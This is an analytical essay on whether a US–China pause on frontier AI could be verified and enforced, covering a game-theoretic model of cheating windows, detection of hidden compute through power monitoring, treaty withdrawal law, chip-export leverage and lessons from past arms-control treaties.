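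| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough monitoring to protect a gain of only 1.5 would reduce each country's payoff by 1.8, so each would do better to race, which has a payoff of 1.0. The minimum and maximum amounts of monitoring are equal when the window is 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time reaches that length at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would no longer agree to continue.

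A fixed detection standard would therefore become inadequate. Inspectors who could find a secret programme within ten months would be quick enough at the beginning of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.61 months. Gan suggests that the parties could tighten the standard over time or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

Nineteen months is short compared with the pauses that campaigners want, which last five years in Plan A and twenty in ControlAI's moratorium. But the deadline in Gan's model comes from growth in the compute that a cheater can use, which an agreement could restrict. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a cheating government couldn't easily add to its hidden stock, and the window would shrink much more slowly, unless the government could divert chips from its declared data centres.

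### What would extend or rule out cooperation

The deadline moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
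| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower is six months behind but has equal compute | never |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cooperation is safer when the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and breaking out becomes no more attractive. In the model's simulations, the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause is 2.3% if the follower does less safety research than the leader and 1.6% if it does as much. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the payoffs. This raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so a response window of 5.44 months is enough to sustain cooperation. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but there is still a net benefit unless that raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

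Halving the cost of monitoring has an even larger effect. The required window falls to 3.45 months, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the required window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months the countries have at the start.

If a government took two months to confirm a finding of cheating and restart its laboratories, the agreement would remain workable for eight fewer months.

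Cooperation is hardest between countries that are nearly equal. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, because it doesn't depend on copying. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which costs too much for the countries to reach an agreement. At half the price they could reach one, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

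If the countries have equally good models, the one that cheats is ahead immediately. The time left to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the countries can't cooperate at all at the original price. If it takes 12 months, they can cooperate until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

Gan's agreement freezes each country at its own level, which keeps the follower behind. A cap set at the leader's level would let the follower catch up without cheating, and the two countries would then be equal, which is the more difficult situation. China would presumably prefer this cap, so the terms most likely to get it to join could also leave both countries less time to respond to cheating.

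How long cooperation lasts also depends on who would win a race. If the leader expected to end up with 60% of strategic control instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and cooperation would end at month 2.9. If the leader's share were 45%, cooperation would last until month 25.7. A follower with more to lose is easier to deter, so a leader could have a security reason to share some of the benefits of AI.

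### How much depends on the assumptions

The values of 1 for survival and 4 for control aren't based on evidence, and Gan doesn't claim they are. The risks of catastrophe are also inputs, and changing them changes the results considerably. Gan bases the rest of the model on the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, much higher than the risk Gan uses. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to restart. The follower would know this, so it would have no reason to fear discovery.

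In that scenario, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe may not hold an agreement together, because it can make the victim of cheating unwilling to respond.

Lowering the risk doesn't help either. With a 28% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat to restart the race is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 5.3. The main example's 18.9 months therefore depends on a fairly favourable level of danger, between this one and the higher one.

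Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, and that this window never shrinks. If growing compute shortened it too, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

Sceptics have the strongest case if a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months to respond, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But the leader restarts with far more research capacity and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. If the aim is to build such AI first, the follower's cheating fails even though the leader did nothing for 36 months. It would succeed if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's data centres.

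More seriously, the model omits the danger from inspection itself. It counts only the resources used for monitoring, whereas Coe and Vaynman argue that governments reject inspections mainly because inspections expose secrets. If that exposure harmed each country as much as using those resources did, the total burden would double and the agreement in the example would never begin.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real evidence can fall far short of that, as the dispute over China's alleged nuclear test shows. If a government argued for three months about an ambiguous satellite image, it would have only nine months of a 12-month window left to respond.

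### Whether inspectors could be quick enough

The 32% target looks achievable in the first year for a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be hard to hide. But Gan's model requires the chance of finding such a cluster within a particular number of months, and nobody has estimated that.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, sets a slower target of finding hidden compute within two years. The reasoning is that a training run beyond a certain length isn't worth starting, because a later run with better hardware and methods would overtake it. If hardware improves by 6% a year, methods improve by 50% and spending grows by 3%, that limit is about 740 days. Detection within two years may be soon enough to stop a slow secret run from being useful, but in Gan's model the follower would already have overtaken the leader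 after one year.

A shorter window also makes cheating harder, because the cheater has to do the same work in less time. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in two years, on more generous assumptions than the 40% efficiency used earlier. Finishing within 6.89 months would take about 70,000 H100s and raise power demand from 32 to about 110 megawatts.

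The cheater could spread those chips among many small sites, but Parshall thinks electricity companies could still find many of them. Even a group of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. British Columbia's electricity company, BC Hydro, compared readings from power lines and customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing similar amounts, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A group of chips behind a factory's meter would be much harder to spot, and Parshall expects that inspectors would have to visit some of the places that could be hosting one.

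At declared sites, inspectors could use frequent power readings to catch training disguised as ordinary use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that the chance of detection grows over a long training run, so inspectors would eventually catch even the hardest cases. This fits Gan's assumption that evidence accumulates with time, but the evidence can deter cheating only if enough of it accumulates while a country still has time to respond.

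A secret programme may not need to be very large. Gan's follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and gets the rest of its progress by borrowing from the leader. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A project near the top of that range could do about as much research as Gan's follower, if it used its chips as well as the leader would. It would also need to keep copying the leader's work, so better security at American laboratories would slow it down even if nobody found it.

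### Why an easy exit can help

A government can lengthen its response window by making sure it can restart quickly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this idea to AI chips fitted with a protected extra processor that can report what the chip has done or restrict what it will do. They compare an agreement that uses the processors only for reporting with one that uses them to block forbidden work. Under the second kind of agreement, the rules would be binding, and changing the restrictions would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating countries.

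Binding rules built into chips would prevent governments from suddenly leaving an agreement, but they could also delay a response to secret cheating. If one government found a way around the rules, its rival's chips would still be locked, and the cheater could build a lead while the rival worked out how to unlock them. With reporting alone, the rival could respond as soon as it discovered the cheating. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement that is easy to leave would probably be more stable. Gan's restart delays support the same conclusion, since any time spent unlocking chips leaves less time to respond.

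Aarne and Petrie's own model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A government has no reason to cheat if

V × (1 − q) × P < 1

where V is the value of winning the race, q is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and P is the chance that the first country to cheat goes on to win. If V is 1.5 and q is 10%, cheating makes sense only if P is above about 74%. Between evenly matched countries, quick detection would keep P near 50%, so a cheater would need a large head start.

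If V is 2, the limit falls to 56%, and even a small head start would justify cheating. A higher risk of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. The inequality implies that no head start is large enough to justify cheating once q exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is 33% when V is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/V, which doesn't follow from their inequality. They also concede that a government would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI, which makes cheating more tempting than their model suggests.

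An agreement that relied only on reporting would be dangerous if a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, before others could respond. Aarne and Petrie didn't find that plausible in 2025, but they worried that such an agreement could collapse suddenly, because each country would have a large stock of unrestricted chips ready for whatever the agreement had forbidden. Binding restrictions on the chips would slow a collapse. A country that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without them, and others would have time to notice.

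The AI Futures Project also thinks that compute left unused during an agreement could lead to very fast progress after it ends. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, warns that a country could gain a big advantage almost instantly by applying software techniques that the agreement had banned. How much this adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without an agreement. Forethought argues that if human extinction was already 99% likely, a much faster race could hardly increase the risk. If the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress slow, the sudden collapse of an agreement could be far more dangerous than never having had one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret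 project.

Limiting the growth of compute would reduce the danger of a sudden collapse and slow the shrinking of Gan's response window. *Additional research for Plan A* raises this as a possible alternative to Plan A, which restricts algorithms while letting compute grow. In the discussion below it, one of Plan A's authors objects that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects, so a large legal stock of chips keeps a secret project relatively weak. In Gan's model, the leader's extra chips don't slow a cheater while the leader is paused, but they help the leader regain the lead once it restarts. Whether to keep adding chips therefore depends on how much damage the cheater could do while it was ahead.

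## Punishment, withdrawal and changes of government

A government that discovers cheating in time must also be willing to respond, and Dodge and Hochberg doubt that it would be. A party could also leave openly, which most arms-control treaties allow at a few months' notice. In either case, no court or police force could make the United States or China comply with an AI agreement. The consequences of leaving might keep them in it, but those would depend largely on what each country could still do to the other when one of them left.

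### The law of leaving a treaty

The general rules for leaving a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party, while the United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. A state can leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets out, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the text doesn't mention leaving, a state can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* describes how divided the drafters were over this rule. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, thought disarmament treaties without an exit clause should bind their members indefinitely. A government that wants to be free to leave an AI treaty should therefore make sure the text includes a withdrawal clause.

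A party can also end a treaty if the other side commits a "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above a cap would surely qualify, but a late declaration wouldn't. The injured party should normally notify the other and wait three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. Three months is a long time in AI, so an agreement should let a party suspend its own obligations much sooner.

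Most arms-control treaties have a standard exit clause, which dates from the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Lawyers dispute whether other states can challenge that decision, but in practice the departing government makes it alone. The notice period is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and a year in the Outer Space Treaty.

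Governments insist on withdrawal clauses because they can't foresee what they will need. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the example of a country outside an AI agreement that acquires enough chips to match the members. A member with no lawful way out might cheat, or might have refused to join. The notice period is meant to stop members from abusing the clause. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a long wait makes it harder for a state to gain by leaving suddenly.

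A two-party treaty ends when either side leaves, but a treaty with many members normally continues without the one that left. If the United States left a global AI treaty, China would therefore still be bound by it unless China also gave notice. Negotiators could avoid this by including a clause that releases all members if either country leaves.

### North Korea's exit

In 1985 North Korea joined the NPT, which bars all but five countries from having nuclear weapons. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency suspected it of hiding plutonium and demanded a special inspection. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then, during talks with the United States, suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials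 accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. It called the withdrawal self-defence and said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS, 2003), but it tested one in October 2006.

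The three months' notice is meant to give the UN Security Council time to act, but North Korea gave it only one day. More than two years later, the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* criticized the Council for still ignoring the exit, even though North Korea had repeatedly said it would make nuclear weapons. Sanctions followed North Korea's first nuclear test, but it tested again in 2009, as the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) records. The United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. Under the rule Helfer describes, a state whose exit doesn't meet the treaty's conditions remains a party, but that didn't stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.

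North Korea's case supports the sceptics. A poor country defied much stronger ones and kept the nuclear weapons it built, because each way of stopping it was too risky for some other country. China didn't want its neighbour to collapse, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery.

But if either the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other could immediately resume developing AI, so leaving would gain a country much less than leaving the NPT gained North Korea. North Korea is also the only country to have left the NPT, which has about 190 members, and the 1994 deal kept its plutonium production frozen for eight years.

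Proposals for an AI agreement differ on how hard it should be to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require twelve months, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government determined to leave would be unlikely to comply. Some might cheat secretly instead, which would give the others no warning.

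### What enforcement costs the enforcer

| Response | Cost to the country using it | Main weakness between the US and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resuming development | renewed risk of catastrophe | not believable from a government that fears the race more than defeat |
| Trade sanctions | lost trade and retaliation | both economies are too large to isolate |
| Chip restrictions | lost sales | less effective as China makes more of its own chips |
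| Automatic return of penalties | the same as the penalties themselves | other countries may ignore them |
| Force | possibly war | both have nuclear weapons |

Treaties often don't specify penalties. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that when members have very different political systems and unequal militaries, they tend to leave punishment informal so that they can fit it to the circumstances. Members of an AI agreement could therefore still punish violations even if the text listed no penalties.

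The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the best-known automatic penalty. Any participant could complain to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran. The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but most of the Council thought it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the procedure couldn't make any country enforce them.

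Something similar might work better with chips. The United States could sell or rent them to China under licences that expired every few months unless both governments certified that the agreement was working. The supply would then stop without a new decision, so a president who wanted to avoid a quarrel would have less opportunity to ignore a violation.

The 2025 draft treaty would also allow force as a last resort, including cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. The precedents cited include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. China does, and few people would want to rely on its promise not to retaliate if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre.

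Punishment is also less likely to reverse a violation in AI than in nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle its centrifuges, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a country may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy of a trained model, even if it has. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Penalties have to deter the training run itself, because a violator may be unable to show afterwards that it has returned to compliance.

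### Throttling as a bargaining threat

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want to use American pressure to get an agreement in the first place. Their premise is that China will not join a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that to get a deal limiting both countries, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development. In practice, throttling would mostly mean restricting China's access to chips.

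When Amodei called for an AI slowdown in September, his essay also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry rejected the proposal. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), compared it to the Hongmen banquet, a feast at which the host planned to have his guest killed. It argued that America was willing to slow down for safety but not to let China narrow the gap, and that American rules on testing and compute monitoring could become a template for holding China back.

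Chinese commentators would probably object to almost any American plan that kept the chip controls. But some Americans describe the aim in similar terms. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a 2 December analysis of American technology controls, hawks believe the United States can safely pace itself only if China slows down at the same time.

The threat can persuade China to sign only if China also believes that signing would end the throttling. It has little reason to believe that now. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting American chips to Chinese developers in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and tightens Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. No offer to relax the rule in return for limits on AI is publicly known.

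China can also make threats, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. That October, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce on tariffs and rare earths that did not change American chip controls (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025, *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*). But in December Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change to fear of trade disruption.

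The American government also wanted money from the chip sales. Bauerle Danzman (2026) reports in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, after Trump had first asked for 20%. The United States thus gave up some of its leverage for money, whereas Goldstein and Salib would have it use that leverage to obtain a limit on AI.

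Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to either tight controls or a bargain. The trade truce expires in January, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions among the things that could strain it. A president who threatened to throttle China's AI industry would have to consider the effect on American factories that need Chinese magnets.

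### Whether the leverage would last

An agreement signed in 2027 would still need enforcing in 2032. Rhodium Group's scenarios run only to 2030. They compare compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips to China through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
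| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same under both policies, strict controls would reduce China's 2030 compute by about 70% if its own chip industry does badly, and by about 40% if it does well. The threat of controls would therefore be weaker if China's chip industry succeeded, but still serious. These figures come from scenarios, not a forecast, and nobody knows how quickly China's chip industry will improve after 2030.

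They also compare policies that begin well before 2030. A cut-off starting in 2030 would hurt China more slowly, because the chips it had already bought would keep working. The draft treaty accounts for this by favouring chip sales between members but treating chipmaking equipment much more cautiously. AI chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them long after a country has left the treaty.

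Renting out chips would preserve more leverage than selling them, since the owner can cut off a customer in minutes. The November rule restricts rented access, but the Commerce Department could still license some of it as a reward for compliance. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, to keep a fixed American advantage. A peg would also allow better exports as China's industry improved, so the United States would still have something worth withholding.

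However, China may not want to depend on a supply that its rival can cut off. AI Frontiers cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, but by November 2026 Bessent was describing "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne). If the Chinese government prefers slower chips that it controls, American chips will be a weak reward. Restrictions would still hurt China, but it would already have accepted much of the disadvantage.

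China's leverage could fade as well. Other countries are building mines and refineries for rare earths, though it will take them years to replace Chinese supply.

### Whether the United States would stay

China has at least as much reason to ask whether the United States would keep its side of a bargain. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but Trump left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later and by 2021 was enriching some uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that a new American president might abandon an agreement even if China complied with it.

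The United States has also joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice in ten years. Obama joined in 2016, and Trump announced the first exit in June 2017. Members couldn't give notice until three years after the agreement took effect and then had to wait another year, so the United States didn't leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden brought it back 107 days later. Trump began the second exit when he returned to office in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

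The long wait made the first exit almost meaningless, because by the time it took effect, voters had elected a president who wanted to stay. An AI agreement could also require notice before withdrawal, but four years would be far too long for a country whose rival might overtake it in one.

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. They included the UN's framework convention on climate change, a treaty the Senate had approved in 1992. The United States also completed its departure from the World Health Organization that month.

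Neither the Iran deal nor the Paris agreement had gone to the Senate. A president can usually abandon a political commitment or an executive agreement, neither of which needs a two-thirds Senate vote, as easily as a predecessor made it. Senate approval gives limited legal protection, since presidents have also left Senate-approved treaties, including the ABM and INF arms-control treaties, without returning to the Senate for a vote. But a two-thirds vote nearly always requires support from both parties, so a later president would offend more people by leaving.

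Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. A 2023 law forbids the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested it, but Congress could write a similar rule for an AI treaty. Congress could also put the treaty's limits on American developers into ordinary law, which would stay in force after a president left the treaty unless Congress repealed it.

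Leaving a treaty damages a country's reputation, though apparently only modestly. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* compared how often countries ratified agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty. Between 1945 and 2010, governments deposited 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties and left unilaterally 572 times. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave, to avoid counting those that followed another out. Over the next seven years, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the country that left, while countries outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. Leaving security and economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects. A government that thought superintelligence was within reach would be unlikely to stay in an AI agreement to avoid a loss this small.

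Chinese assessments of the United States often focus more on its motives than on its record of leaving agreements. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a meeting in Beijing at which its author mentioned Soviet–American cooperation on nuclear weapons. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese counterpart replied. In September, Chinese experts told Global Times that the Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who didn't were both trying to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Someone who believes that won't expect a change of government in Washington to help.

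China has made fewer dramatic exits from treaties than the United States, but it has sometimes stayed in a treaty while refusing to comply, as it did over the South China Sea ruling. An open exit is in some ways easier for other countries to deal with, because they know they need to respond. The American record is more worrying for a promise whose benefits arrive late. If China had to open its data centres in 2027 in return for chips delivered until 2032, it would be relying on a president Americans hadn't yet elected. Both countries would be safer exchanging small concessions simultaneously every few months.

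### Making it easier to stay

Technical progress would give governments reasons to leave the agreement even if nobody changed their minds about AI. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 (the rate assumed earlier) and 60 each year. At a factor of 60, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ within two years to keep restricting the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level below which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". If governments don't also restrict research into more efficient training, they may reach that point before the first scheduled review.

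Under the draft treaty, a review conference would meet every three years, and the technical body could change the thresholds in between unless the governing council vetoed a change. This is much better than requiring a new treaty each time. But if the old threshold stays in force when the parties disagree, a country that benefits from new training methods can block any change. If the threshold instead falls on a fixed schedule unless both governments agree to pause it, the agreement can keep up with progress without a new negotiation, though a government that dislikes the schedule has more reason to leave.

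Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for success that would end the treaty. For AI, he recommends an initial five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government might find it easier to wait for a known date than to withdraw from a ban with no end. But developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last year preparing to race, and companies would know when to lobby.

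Members also need to keep receiving something they would lose by leaving. The draft treaty would let them keep buying and running AI chips under supervision, while countries outside it would lose access to the supply. That access would matter a lot to a country that can't make its own chips, but it would matter less to China each year, so an agreement would probably also have to offer a share in the profits or uses of advanced AI.

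The hardest benefit to offer China is a chance to catch up. If China won't accept permanent second place, as Goldstein and Salib argue, freezing both countries at their current levels would give it a reason to leave the agreement as soon as it thought it could win. A common cap would be fairer, but in Gan's model, countries with equal capabilities have less time to respond to cheating. The two governments might compromise by letting China close part of the gap on a published timetable, with stricter inspections at each step, but neither has publicly proposed anything like this.

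## How past arms-control and technology agreements lasted or failed

Countries, including rivals, have agreed to unequal terms before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, and Japan left at the end of 1936. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave poorer countries ten more years than rich ones to stop making CFCs, and it is still in force. The sceptics' sixth premise is that agreements fail in the cases most like AI. Whether that's true depends on which cases are most like AI and what counts as failure.

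### What the Uppsala database counts

The broadest evidence comes from a database of arms-control agreements at Uppsala University, which a team led by Magnus Öberg released in 2024 and enlarged in 2025 (Alva Myrdal Centre, *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*). *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 128 agreements, which run from 1817 to 2021, by how much oversight they provide. The agreements with the most oversight let someone confirm what governments report. Others only require governments to report on themselves, and weaker ones only let a member raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40%, has no oversight.

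The decline in new agreements with verification is also discouraging. Governments concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Tefera and colleagues call this the "Great Expiry" and think governments can agree to strong verification only at rare political moments.

Governments inspect each other in nearly all the bilateral arrangements, according to Uppsala University's breakdown of the same data, so Tefera and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the verified agreements as having independent inspectors. They also count the SALT agreements of the 1970s as examples of independent inspection, though satellites did the checking and no inspector visited a missile site. The coding varies slightly between teams, with one finding 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and another finding 99 in 33. All of these analyses came out of a two-day research event in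 April 2026, so they are best treated as preliminary.

The bigger problem is that the analysis counts treaty provisions but doesn't measure compliance. An agreement without oversight may still work well. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. The agreement provided for no inspectors, and its limits are still in force.

The number of new agreements in the 2000s understates how much inspection was taking place, because older agreements were still in force. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under START I until December 2009. When Bush and Putin signed another treaty on warheads in 2002, they added no inspections, partly because those under START I were already running. Very little replaced the older agreements when they ended, however.

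The database also omits failed negotiations, so it can't show how often rivals tried to reach an agreement and gave up. The dataset Kreps compiled in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* includes every agreement proposed since 1945 and would be a better place to look.

Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, used the Uppsala data to study why some countries sign treaties but never ratify them. The number of verification mechanisms in a treaty made no significant difference, and if anything, treaties with more of them had slightly fewer signatories that failed to ratify. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants strict checks on AI, but the study only covers countries that signed, so it misses any that inspections deterred from signing. Sánchez García and colleagues think domestic politics matters more than treaty design. They also cite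 an assessment of AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, which found average compliance of 53%.

In the ranking by Wan and colleagues, the four agreements that scored highest for verification were START I, New START, the INF Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. All four have expired or collapsed, while the treaties on biological weapons, Antarctica and the seabed scored under 20 out of 100 and are still in force. This doesn't show that inspections make treaties fail, because rivals demand strict checks when a limit makes them give up something they value, and those are the limits that governments later want to leave. The seabed treaty required little sacrifice because hardly anyone wanted to put nuclear weapons there.

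### Limits between rival powers

The Washington treaty dealt with the most expensive military technology of its day. It capped the battleship tonnage of the five largest navies, stopped most new construction for ten years, and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Diplomats negotiated it in under three months. There were no inspectors, so governments relied on spies and naval attachés, and on battleships being hard to hide.

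In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as both the most ambitious arms-control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, though the US Navy argued that another clause allowed the difference. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20% heavier than announced. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan started building it in November 1937, after the treaty had ended. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected.

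Cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gives the sceptics some support, but most of it was in the size of individual ships, and Japan didn't build a secret battle fleet. When its navy would no longer accept 60% of the American tonnage, Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The treaty also shifted the competition into cruisers, because it didn't limit their numbers. A cap on AI training runs would probably also push developers towards whatever it left out.

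The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles, on the theory that a well-defended country would be more tempted to strike first. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports speculation that the Soviet Union had been testing the limits. It had already put similar radars as far as 400 kilometres inland without an American reaction. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

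The United States also interpreted the treaty loosely. When the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based defence, a special legal unit in the Pentagon approved each test under classified rules. Soviet lawyers never saw the rules, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on that basis.

Neither dispute ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002, after thirty years, because he wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

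The INF Treaty went further than either of these because it eliminated weapons that both countries had already deployed. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the United States, Russia was flight-testing a banned cruise missile by the end of the 2000s. The Obama administration made the accusation public in 2014, and Trump left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the accusation throughout. By then there were no inspections to help settle the dispute, though inspectors at one factory might have missed the new missile anyway. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of similar missiles.

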